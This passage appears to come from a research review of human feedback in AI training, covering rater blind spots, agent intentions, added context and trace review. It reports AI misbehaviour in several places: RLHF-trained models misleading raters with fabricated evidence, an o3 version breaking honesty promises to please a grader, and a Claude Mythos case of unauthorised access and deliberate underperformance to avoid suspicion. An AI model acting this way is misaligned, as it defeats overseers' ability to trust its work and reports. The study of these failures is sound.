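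### Raters who run out of time

A rater without enough time to read the full record is in a similar position to one who has only part of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied such raters in two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the help of a model's answer and argument. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

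The researchers used 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after training. They did not train the models on these raters' answers. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

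Training made people more likely to approve the models' work but barely improved its correctness. In the table, "wrong verdicts" covers all judgements, while "wrong work approved" covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong work approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
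| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judging it did worse than chance. They made just as much effort, using the full three minutes in the reading task. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of their faulty programs passed every test a rater wrote.

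The training behind these results had serious flaws, although the results look like deceptive inflation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only a short extract, which in 86–88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward mainly by learning to sound convincing.

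Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and a newer model, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They then kept their other changes but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but they may not be the only reason it learned to mislead. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two training set-ups, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

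Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters often cannot check everything either. On that reading, the experiment supports Lang and colleagues' argument, since a judge who could not see the passage rewarded persuasive arguments. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would try to give both the model and the judge the text they need. The repeat also doesn't show how much it matters what the judge alone can see, because Chandna and colleagues gave the passage to both the judge and the model.

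### Agents that learn what the grader wants

In Lang and colleagues' theory, an agent can exploit a rater's blind spot without having a model of the rater, since training favours whatever behaviour scored well. An agent that has learned to work out what its rater wants is a greater concern, because it might exploit a blind spot it never encountered in training.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of training and without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. The first copy should be the more honest one if the model follows the leadership,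 and the second if it follows the grader. The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

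The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority preferred different code styles, such as single or double quotation marks. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority in a test on short programming tasks.

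These experiments used an automatic grader, so they don't show how the models would treat a human rater. They also covered mainly coding, where models get plenty of practice at passing tests during training. But a model can also take a human checker's beliefs into account. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

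Giving raters a fuller view would remove the reward for hiding things, provided that they can use what they see. But if an agent has already learned to hide things, its good behaviour under a fuller view is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, because it may have learned only where people look.

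## Does knowing an agent's intentions improve a judgement?

Even a complete record of what an agent did may not show why. Suppose a user asks a robot to lift a cup. The robot reaches out, closes its gripper around the cup and stops without moving it. The robot may have tried to lift the cup and misjudged its weight, or it may have been trying to push the cup off the table. Its intention determines whether it needs a better estimate of weight or a different goal.

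Intentions matter in training mainly because they help predict what an agent will do next. Two robots with different intentions might behave the same way with a heavy cup, but given a lighter cup, one would lift it and the other would push it onto the floor. If two agents would behave identically in every situation, a trainer would have no reason to treat them differently.

### Goals, knowledge and reasons

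A rater could learn the agent's goal, what it knew when it acted, or the reason it gave for acting. The agent's goal and knowledge are facts about it, but the reason it gave is a statement, which can be false. If a robot says it put a cup down because the cup was hot, a rater can check its sensor log to see whether it had detected the heat, but the log can't show that the heat was why it put the cup down.

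Raters who don't know what an agent believes or intends tend to guess. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a man try to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot was looking away. Afterwards, 19% of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the man was deceiving it, although such robots arguably have no beliefs about other people's minds. Those viewers were then less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot. Accurate information about the robot might have prevented this mistake.

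The two main objections to telling raters about an agent's intentions are that the information may be wrong, especially if it comes from the agent, and that good intentions may excuse bad results. If a robot tries to move a user's cup from the table and fails, the user gains nothing from the effort, and raters who give credit for it may teach the robot to only appear to try.

### Showing what a robot is trying to do

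In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show a robot's goal when it can't complete a task. Their software keeps the gripper where the robot got stuck and moves the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the gripper would have gone. If the robot can't lift a heavy cup, for example, its elbow rises while its gripper stays on the cup. The robot makes this movement three times, moving faster into each attempt than back.

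In the study, 120 people watched videos of a robot attempting one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup that was too heavy or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new movements, and half saw the robot repeat the failed action. Everyone then ranked the robot's possible goals and the possible causes of its failure.

| Measure | Repeated failure | New movements |
|---|---|---|
| People who identified the correct goal | 60% | 95% |
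| Average rank of the correct goal, out of four | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Average rank of the correct cause, out of five | 3.02 | 1.98 |

The new movements helped most when the robot was pushing a shelf. They helped less when it reached for the cup, because people could already guess its goal.

Participants then compared the two kinds of movement. They rated the robot with the new movements as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it, even though it had failed just as completely. The higher ratings may be partly reasonable, since a person who knows why a robot is stuck can help it, but they could also reflect leniency. The study didn't test whether people's trust matched how well the robot would do on other tasks.

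The movements also don't prove what the robot's goal was. The software calculates them from a goal the researchers supply, so it could produce equally convincing lifting movements for a robot that was pursuing something else. Expressive robots also don't always get better ratings. According to IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, expressive cues seem to make people see a robot's mistake as a social offence instead of a technical fault.

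### The motives people supply themselves

People readily explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke gave 90 people pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot, and found that participants interpreted the person's and the robot's behaviour very similarly.

De Graaf and Malle used a longer list of behaviours in two studies, with 126 and 239 participants. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Each participant judged either only human acts or only robot acts, rating how desirable and how intentional each act was from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was from 0 to 7. In one example, a nurse brings a big present to an ill boy. One resulting paper lists acts that people judged similarly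 for humans and robots, and the other lists acts that they judged differently.

Wachowiak and colleagues asked language models to rate the same acts. For acts that people judged alike, ratings by GPT-4, a model from 2023, correlated at 0.83 with human ratings. But no model came close to predicting how people's ratings would change when a robot replaced a human. Newer models may do better, but a developer who uses a language model as a rater should not assume that its ratings reflect people's expectations of robots.

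People can also suspect bad motives when an agent is generous. In *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), a man or a small humanoid robot said he or it had cookies left over from eating with friends, then offered some people a cookie and others a cookie plus $2 for eating it. The participants were 466 people online, who saw pictures, and 224 people on a university campus, who didn't know they were in a study. The table shows how many accepted.

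| Who made the offer | Cookie alone | Cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, in a picture | 26% | 12% |
| Robot, in a picture | 53% | 40% |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% |

The money made people less likely to accept in all four cases. Online participants also rated whether the agent had hidden reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding the money raised the average rating from 3.3 to 5.1 for the man and from 2.8 to 4.0 for the robot.

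A later experiment measured suspicion of the agent separately from suspicion of the people behind it. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, asked 855 people to imagine buying a used car listed at $31,500. A human or robot seller reduced the price by about 5% or 85%. The larger discount increased suspicion that the seller had a hidden agenda by 1.3 points out of 7 for the human and 0.6 for the robot. It also increased suspicion of the dealership's manager, by 1.1 and 0.5 points. Even so, the odds of a purchase were 2.8 times higher with the larger discount when the seller was human and 7.5 times higher when it was a robot.

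These experiments suggest that people still consider an agent's intentions when they aren't told what those intentions are. An agent that does unexpected extra work for a user could seem suspicious, and the rater may be thinking about the company that built it. Explaining the technology may not help. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, which describes a study of seven real incidents in which AI systems had caused moral violations, reports that information about the algorithm made people more likely to see the AI as having a mind, which in turn made its actions seem more intentional and more wrong.

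### What the agent knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, studied how an agent's knowledge affects blame. In their story, Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a rainy season the rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody becomes ill, but in a dry season many people do. Each of 513 participants read one of the twelve versions and rated how much blame Jarvis deserved, from 1 to 7.

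What Jarvis knew influenced the answers far more than whether anybody became ill. The researchers measured each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.219 for knowledge and 0.002 for the outcome.

The figure for outcomes combines effects that ran in opposite directions, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Baron and Hershey's finding that people rate decisions lower when they end badly. If the pollution caused illness, people put more blame on a human or company that hadn't known about it, but less on a robot that had. The interaction between outcome and agent had a partial eta squared of 0.040, which is small but twenty times the figure for the outcome alone.

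Stuart and Kneer suspect that when a robot causes harm, people look for a human who is really responsible. They warn that a robot trained on such feedback could learn to prefer situations with a higher risk of harming people, because it would receive less blame when the harm occurred.

Learning what an agent knew can also change people's beliefs about what it wanted. Participants who read that Jarvis knew about the pollution were more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted it (partial eta squared 0.132), although on average they still disagreed that Jarvis did. A developer who tells raters only what the agent knew may therefore also influence their view of its goal.

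Excusing ignorance can also cause problems in training. Suppose an agent deletes a user's only copy of a file without checking for a backup. If raters are lenient because the agent didn't know there was no backup, training gives it little reason to check next time, and may even favour agents that avoid finding out. Raters should probably consider what the agent could easily have discovered as well as what it knew.

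### When a reason helps

Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019), in which people blamed robots more than humans for certain decisions with harmful consequences. Malle and colleagues suggested that people may not allow robots the same moral justifications. Stuart and Kneer did not find this extra blame, but Jarvis never gave a justification, so their experiment doesn't test that explanation. In *I don't believe you* (2019), the effect of a robot's attempt to restore trust depended on how the researchers had framed its offence, so the same statement may work after one kind of failure but not another.

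A reason also has to be plausible coming from the agent that gives it. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, repeated the cookie experiment online with 292 people and asked whether the agent might really have been eating cookies with friends. The average rating was 5.5 out of 7 for the man and 2.8 for the robot. The less plausible people found the story, the worse they thought the agent's intentions were and the less they trusted the agent.

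The researchers measured plausibility but did not vary it, so people may have doubted the story because they were already suspicious. Plausibility is also different from truth. If an agent's real reason is strange, raters may trust an ordinary false one more, and training on their approval would then reward the false reason.

### From blame to comparison

Most of these experiments asked people whether they blamed or trusted an agent, or would accept its offer, but raters usually have to say which of two clips is better. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes blame as depending on whether the agent could have acted differently, foresaw the consequences and broke a norm intentionally. A rater comparing two clips may not need to answer any of these questions. If two robots each drop a cup by accident, a rater may blame neither and still prefer the clip in which the cup doesn't break.

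Even similar moral questions can produce different answers. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people rated the morality of the same conduct at an average of 53 for an AI and 62 for a human, but their ratings of how wrong or permissible it was did not differ significantly between the two. The imaginary car buyers likewise became both more suspicious of the seller and more willing to buy.

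The claim that information which changes blame will also change comparisons is therefore an inference. Researchers could test it by showing the same pair of clips to several groups, telling each group something different about the agent's goal, and checking the answers against a known reward function. Dandekar and colleagues did something similar with beliefs about ability in their car experiment, but they had no correct answers for comparison.

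### When the reward model doesn't know the intention

If information about intentions does strongly affect raters, it can create contradictory training data. Suppose raters compare the failed reach for the cup with a clip of the robot standing still. 90% prefer the reach when they know the robot was trying to lift the cup, but only 10% do when they know it was trying to push the cup off the table. Each goal accounts for half of the cases.

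The two clips of the reach are identical, and the reward model receives only the clips. The share of raters it sees preferring the reach is:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The table shows what the model would learn with and without the robot's goal.

| Information given to the reward model | Predicted preference for the reach | Reward for reaching minus reward for standing still |
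|---|---|---|
| Clips, with the goal of lifting | 90% | 2.2 |
| Clips, with the goal of pushing | 10% | −2.2 |
| Clips only | 50% | 0 |

Without the goals, the model learns that reaching and standing still are equally good, although raters have a strong preference in both cases. Collecting more comparisons only reinforces this error. The developer may also conclude that the raters are careless, because their answers look random to anyone who doesn't know what they were told.

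An uneven mixture causes a different mistake. If the robot is trying to lift the cup in 80% of cases, the overall preference in the model's training data is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The model then rewards the reach every time, even when the robot is trying to push the cup onto the floor. The mixture can also change as the agent learns, which would make old comparisons misleading even if raters' standards stayed the same.

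A reward model given the same information as the raters could learn both preferences in the table. But if that information comes from the agent, the agent can increase its reward by 2.2 − (−2.2) = 4.4 just by claiming that it was trying to lift the cup. Training would then teach it to make that claim, whatever its real goal.

A developer could instead leave intentions out of the comparisons and use them to decide what to fix. A comparison can show that a successful lift is better than a failed reach, but not whether the failure came from a poor estimate of weight or from the wrong goal. An engineer who knows the cause could give the robot practice with heavier cups or change the reward for pushing things off tables.

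### Finding out what an AI intended

All these uses depend on accurate information about the agent. Its knowledge is the easiest part to check, because a log can record the files it opened and the images its camera took, though not whether it used them. The user's instructions are also easy to record, but the goal they set may differ from the goal the agent pursued.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal intentions that aren't apparent from their behaviour. In the Claude Mythos case described earlier, the stated reasoning showed that the model had submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion. But if developers reward reasoning that looks good to raters, models may learn to write better-looking reasoning without changing their intentions. Reviewers can also approve a wrong answer because the steps leading to it look reasonable.

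Testers can also put the agent in situations where different goals would lead to different actions. Suppose the robot that failed to reach the heavy cup is equally likely to have been trying to lift it or push it. The tester replaces the cup with a light one, which the robot would raise 90% of the time if it were trying to lift it and 5% of the time if it were trying to push it. If the robot raises the cup, the probability that it was trying to lift it becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.

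This assumes that the robot has the same goal in both attempts and behaves normally during the test. A capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues' method, described earlier, reduces that risk, but it shows only a model's general tendency to follow its grader, not what the model was trying to do in a particular clip.

Another option is to translate a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works, into readable text. The translation would not depend on what the model writes, but it could be wrong.

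A tool that detects an agent's intentions can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to decide a rater's verdict. Suppose it correctly identifies good and bad intentions 90% of the time, and 20 of an agent's 1,000 attempts involve a bad intention. The tool will flag 18 of those 20, but also 98 of the other 980. Raters who treat every flag as proof will wrongly mark down those 98 attempts. If they instead treat flags as a reason to investigate, they can find 18 of the 20 bad attempts by examining 116 records rather than 1,000.

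## Does added context change which answer raters prefer?

When someone asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?", the better answer depends on who is asking. A healthy adult may want to hear about antioxidants and alertness, but a person with high blood pressure needs to know about the risks. A rater comparing two answers usually knows nothing about the user and has to guess.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the coffee question to argue that many comparisons of language models have no clear right answer. They examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% asked for an opinion, and 18% lacked essential information, such as which league the user meant by "the best team in the league". Some queries fell into more than one group.

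### Inventing a user for each question

The researchers' solution was to give raters a short, invented interview with the user. Three language models each labelled whether a query needed more context and, if so, generated up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers. For the coffee query, one question might be "Do you have hypertension?" The researchers kept the 1,881 queries that all three models marked as needing context, and only the follow-up questions that all three marked as important. One of the three, GPT-4o, then selected one answer to each question so that the answers described a consistent user. The 251 people who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

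The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, raters saw only the query and two answers. In the second, they saw the same answers along with the interview. In the third, the models also had the interview when they wrote the answers. Three people judged each of 100 examples for every condition and every pair of models, for a total of 2,700 judgements. Five language models also judged the examples.

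Agreement, measured as the share of judgements that match the majority, rose in every case. Among human raters, agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only the raters saw the interview, and by 3 to 9 points when the answers used it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant. Among the model judges, the increases ranged from 3 to 11 points and all were significant.

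Agreement among the human raters was 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it. The figures without context are close to what random choice would produce, since three people who call a tie one time in ten and otherwise choose at random would score about 69% on this measure.

The next table shows how often each model in a pair won, as a percentage, with ties making up the rest.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges | Context for judges and models |
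|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 – Jamba 1.5 | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 – Jamba 1.5 | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Comparing the first and second conditions is the fairest test of context, because the answers stayed the same. The model judges changed their overall winner in all three pairs, although Claude's original lead was only 0.3 points. Human raters kept the same winner in every pair, though Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. In the third condition, people favoured a different model in two pairs, but they were reading different answers. That result shows which models use context better, but it is little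 evidence of whether context changes a person's view of the same two answers.

With context, the share of raters' explanations that relied on surface features such as style and length was 5 to 7 percentage points lower. This may be partly because people who saw the interview first had to check each answer against every item in it, and the researchers counted "followed the context" as a reason about content.

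### Pairs in which context decides the winner

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples designed so that context would change which of two answers to the same request is better. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the history of the dish is better for a student in a nutrition class, while an answer about sales is better for a student entering a business competition.

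In samples of 100, people's choices matched the intended answer 95% of the time when the context was a scenario like these, and 97% when it was a one-line criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched 75% and 90% of the time. Some models largely ignored the context. When told to prefer bad answers, a small version of Llama 3 still chose the answer that users had originally liked 70% of the time. These are old models. The examples show that context can reverse a preference, but they don't measure how often it does so for ordinary requests.

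Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, found that people's preferences between summaries of real news articles could reverse when the summaries' purpose changed. People preferred the model StableLM to FlanT5 for 54% of articles, but for 47% when asked to imagine monitoring the news for important world events. With only 100 articles, that change could be chance. The reversal was much larger between StableLM and GPT-4. People preferred StableLM 21% of the time overall, but 76% when asked which summary best captured the main details. However, this question told people to judge a single quality, so it changed the standard of judgement as well as the purpose of the summary.

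### Real users and longer conversations

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to safety in *Safe for Whom?*. They asked professionals in health and finance to invent clients who were more or less vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness. A language model then scored advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7. The same advice scored about 5 when the judge had no information about the user and about 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable one. Including up to five facts about the user in the question itself did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not check the scores against human judgements, and people may react less strongly to context, as they did in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment.

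People can agree almost perfectly on whether context is relevant. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should apply a stored preference, reports that two annotators gave the same answer in 99% of 400 situations. But users do not necessarily prefer an answer that uses relevant facts about them.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which users rated answers to their own questions. The 87 participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves and recent events in their lives. For each question, a model wrote one answer using these memories and one without them. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%. When it was told to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

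Automatic judges chose the answers with memories much more often than participants did. Among 291 pairs about which participants felt strongly, participants chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while two automatic judges with access to the same memories chose it 67% and 81% of the time. The judges predicted the participants' choices with 58% and 53% accuracy, about the same as the 55% from always choosing the answer without memories. The researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so the personal details in them may matter less in everyday use.

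The same study raises a doubt about the reasons people give for their choices. In a formula fitted to participants' preferences, the two strongest predictors were how many more headings an answer had and how much longer it was, followed by the relevance of the memories. Participants knew their own circumstances better than an interview could describe them, yet presentation still seems to have affected their choices.

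In a longer conversation, the earlier messages are part of the context. *Amulet* (2025) has a judge read the whole conversation and choose between two versions of the final reply. *TurnWise* (2026) finds that skill in long conversations differs from skill at answering single questions, and *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a person's past ratings and messages to predict how satisfied they will be with each reply. All three use automatic judges, so they don't show how a human rater's choice would change after reading ten earlier messages instead of two.

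### How much text to show

Research on machine translation has tested this more directly by showing people the same material as single sentences or as whole documents. In 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* reported that a system had matched human translators, which it defined as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine and human translations. The raters had scored single sentences in random order.

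In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to compare the system's translations with human translations of the same news. Four judged which version better expressed the meaning of the Chinese, and four judged which was better English. The table leaves out ties.

| Question | Human version preferred, single sentences | Human version preferred, whole documents |
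|---|---|---|
| Which better expresses the meaning? | 46% | 58% |
| Which is better English? | 62% | 69% |

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that when raters judged meaning, the difference between human and machine translations was not significant for single sentences but was significant for whole documents. In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". In another example, a festival becomes the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in an article's second sentence. A rater who sees only that sentence, without the Chinese original, has little reason to object.

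Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better, so their study has no independent check on which translation raters should have preferred. The machine translation's inconsistent names support the assumption. But the system translated each sentence separately, so it was prone to inconsistency across a document. Raters who see the whole article might mark a system down less if it also used the whole article as context.

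Raters often need less than a whole document. In *On the Same Page?*, Castilho (2020) cites a survey of 300 sentences from reviews, subtitles and literature. About a third could not be translated properly without more context, and 23% of those, or about 8% of all the sentences, required more than two previous sentences. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), another reassessment of the 2018 system, showed raters only the sentences before and after the one they were judging. That context would settle many ambiguities, but raters could miss an app whose name changes ten sentences later.

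Longer texts can also make raters agree less. Castilho had five professional translators judge either sentences or documents. When they chose between two translations, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.36 and 0.29 on two sets of sentences but 0.22 and 0.19 on documents. When they rated how much of the meaning a translation kept, agreement was 0.13 and 0.34 for sentences and close to zero for documents. Läubli and colleagues had also found lower agreement on meaning for documents, although it was the document ratings that revealed the difference between human and machine translation. A document mixes good and bad sentences, and two careful raters may weigh them differently.

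Raters can instead judge one sentence at a time while the whole document stays on the screen. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that people who worked this way agreed more in their document ratings, though they spent up to 68% longer on each sentence. A developer could try the same with agents by asking raters to judge a two-second clip but letting them watch the minute before it.

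### Agreement that comes from the instructions

Context can also produce agreement without better judgement. Pitis and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the context simply states which answer is preferred. Every rater would then agree, but the hard part of the decision would have passed to whoever wrote the context. Their analysis divides a reward model's error into two parts:

total error ≤ error with the right context + difference made by assuming the wrong context

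Suppose the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure, and a cautious answer is worth 2 points more to them than an enthusiastic one. The reward model estimates this difference as 1.5 for people with high blood pressure and −1 for healthy people. If it scores the answers as though the user were healthy, its error is 2 − (−1) = 3. Misjudging the answers for the right user accounts for 0.5 of that error, and scoring them for the wrong user accounts for the other 2.5. Raters who all read the same description can agree on which answer suits it, but their agreement doesn't show whether the description fits the person who asked.

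Malaviya and colleagues told the model judges to check each answer against the requirements in the interview and choose the one that met more of them. The rise in agreement among those judges therefore partly measures how well they followed a checklist. The users were invented, so nobody could ask them which answer they would have wanted.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers scored documents against criteria written by legal experts, the document meant to be better scored higher 54% of the time, counting ties as half. When they instead said which of two documents they preferred, the figure was 67%. Judgements took a median of 4.7 minutes with the criteria and 1.9 minutes without them.

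Telling these lawyers what to reward did not help them recover the intended order. The better documents were also usually longer. The researchers ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have been using length as a shortcut, although favouring longer documents is not necessarily a mistake, since thorough legal work may need more words.

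### Raters with no settled preference

Asking the actual user avoids an invented context, but it only helps if the user has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't have one. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again months later. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to another.

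Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two existing sets of ratings. In the first, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In the second set, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

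These findings show that unstable ratings are common enough to matter, but they don't show that most preferences are unreal. The researchers classified 25 of 44 repeated ratings as showing no real preference, but they had selected those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The more consistent raters rated requests as more harmful on average, which doesn't prove that they were right. Raters also gave scores instead of choosing between answers, and a person who uses a 100-point scale loosely may still choose reliably between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

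In the study of chatbot memories, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs they had felt strongly about and 59% for the rest. Pitis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which different people agreed about 65% of the time. The materials differed and the group was small, but these participants agreed with themselves hardly more often than different people agreed with each other. Some disagreement among raters may therefore come from unstable answers rather than different values.

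The 68% has at least two explanations. Everyone might have a settled preference on every pair but give the wrong answer 20% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or people might have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Critics of Ghafouri and colleagues' view say that better statistical models of rater error can handle inconsistent answers. That works in the first case, because averaging many answers recovers the preference, but in the second case most pairs have no preference to recover. Asking a third and fourth time would help tell the cases apart, because in the second case some pairs would always get the same answer while the answers to others would keep changing.

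Forcing a choice makes the second case harder to notice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes two model judges that gave competing answers nearly equal scores, differing on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but still picked winners when they had to choose. The winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Human raters who avoid calling ties could produce similar data.

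Context can still help with some of these problems. If raters learn that the question about Kanye came from a teacher preparing a class debate, they have a reason to treat a neutral reply as balanced, and to judge it the same way a week later. Defining "helpful" can stop raters from using different meanings of the word, a problem that repeated ratings can't reveal because each rater may apply their own meaning consistently. Context also changes the task from choosing the answer the rater likes to choosing the one that would suit a particular user, which can depend on facts, such as whether caffeine is risky for someone with high blood pressure.

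But added context can't reveal a preference the rater doesn't have. If a rater has no view on two greetings, the most accurate response is a tie. If an instruction leads the rater to make a firm choice anyway, that choice reflects the view of whoever wrote the instruction. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items to check for this. A developer could show raters some comparisons again a few days later, with the same facts about the user worded differently. If the choices change with the wording, the added context has not given raters a stable basis for judgement.

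## Do fuller records help people find an agent's errors?

Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, asks a web agent how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save them over four visits. The agent can't find the youth price, so it estimates one and does the arithmetic correctly. Someone who sees only the final figure can't tell that the agent guessed the youth price.

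One view is that reviewers need the whole trace, because any step might contain the error and a summary might leave that step out. The theory of hidden events described earlier supports this, since training can reward mistakes that raters never see. The opposing view is that people do not read long records carefully, so they need a selected record that ties each piece of evidence to a requirement the answer must meet. For the aquarium, such a record would show where each price came from and warn that one is an estimate.

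### What a trace contains

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the traces of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. A trace begins with the user's request and the agent's plan. Under each step of the plan, it lists the agent's actions with a short description of each, then summarises them as a group. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot of the browser. The trace ends with the final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it.

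A screenshot shows what was in the browser, although the software sometimes took it before the page had loaded. It is better evidence than the descriptions and summaries, which the agent writes itself and can get wrong. One participant who ordered a pizza with two side dishes read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

A list of actions also shows little about what the agent didn't do. It may leave out a better website that the agent never opened, or not make clear that the agent looked for a price and didn't find it.

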